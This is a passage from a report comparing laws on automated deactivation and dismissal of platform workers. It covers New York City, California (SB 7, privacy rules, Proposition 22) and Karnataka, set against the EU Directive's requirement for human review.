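Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, challenged the ordinance in federal court, partly on free speech grounds. In December 2024 the judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. The ordinance requires human review, which is less exact than the Directive's wording because "review" can mean approving what software has already decided. In practice, the duty to investigate narrows the difference, since an employee who has to investigate a complaint cannot simply approve the software's decision.

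New York City took a similar approach for ride-hailing drivers. Its council passed a law in December 2025 and overrode the mayor's veto the following month. Under the law, companies need just cause or a genuine economic reason to deactivate a driver, and they must give notice except in cases of egregious misconduct. A just-cause rule lets a driver contest the reason for a deactivation even when an employee made the decision carefully. The drivers in the New York survey whose appeals to Uber and Lyft had failed could not appeal on that basis.

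### California

California came close to adopting a general rule on automated dismissals. Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers. An employer that relied mainly on the software's output would have needed a human reviewer to examine that output along with other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations or witness statements.

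Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about automated decisions but thought the bill was too broad, in particular because its notice requirements would have covered even harmless software. He objected more to those requirements than to the idea that a person should decide on a dismissal. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a successor, Senate Bill 947, in early 2026.

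California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that address many of the same issues. They apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision-maker in significant decisions, including suspending or terminating employees and independent contractors. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Companies already using automated technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

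This definition is more precise than Britain's and close to the GDPR guidelines, but it has a different consequence. A company without such a person may still let software close the account if people can opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn them. Most platforms would probably choose appeals, because letting drivers opt out in advance would require a separate human process. A driver who had to appeal would lose income until the appeal succeeded.

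Drivers classed as contractors under California's Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that Uber and other platforms financed, have a contractual right to appeal a termination. Their agreement must state the grounds on which the company can terminate it. The measure does not require a human to make the decision to terminate.

### Karnataka

The Indian state of Karnataka passed an act on platform workers in 2025. Most of it concerns social security, but it also requires contracts to list the grounds for termination. Platforms must normally give workers 14 days' notice and valid written reasons before ending their engagement.

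Platforms must explain how automated systems affect matters such as pay and work allocation, and must give workers a human contact for questions. A courier in Bengaluru can therefore ask a person why orders have stopped. That person need not have made the decision, and the duty to answer questions does not by itself give them the power to reverse it.

The notice requirement may protect the courier more than the contact does. Two weeks' notice gives a courier wrongly accused of fraud time to correct the mistake while still earning. In the EU, a platform employee who reviews the case carefully can still lawfully close the account the same day. But notice before termination is little help to a courier whom software blocks for a single Saturday, whereas the Directive would require a person to decide on that block.
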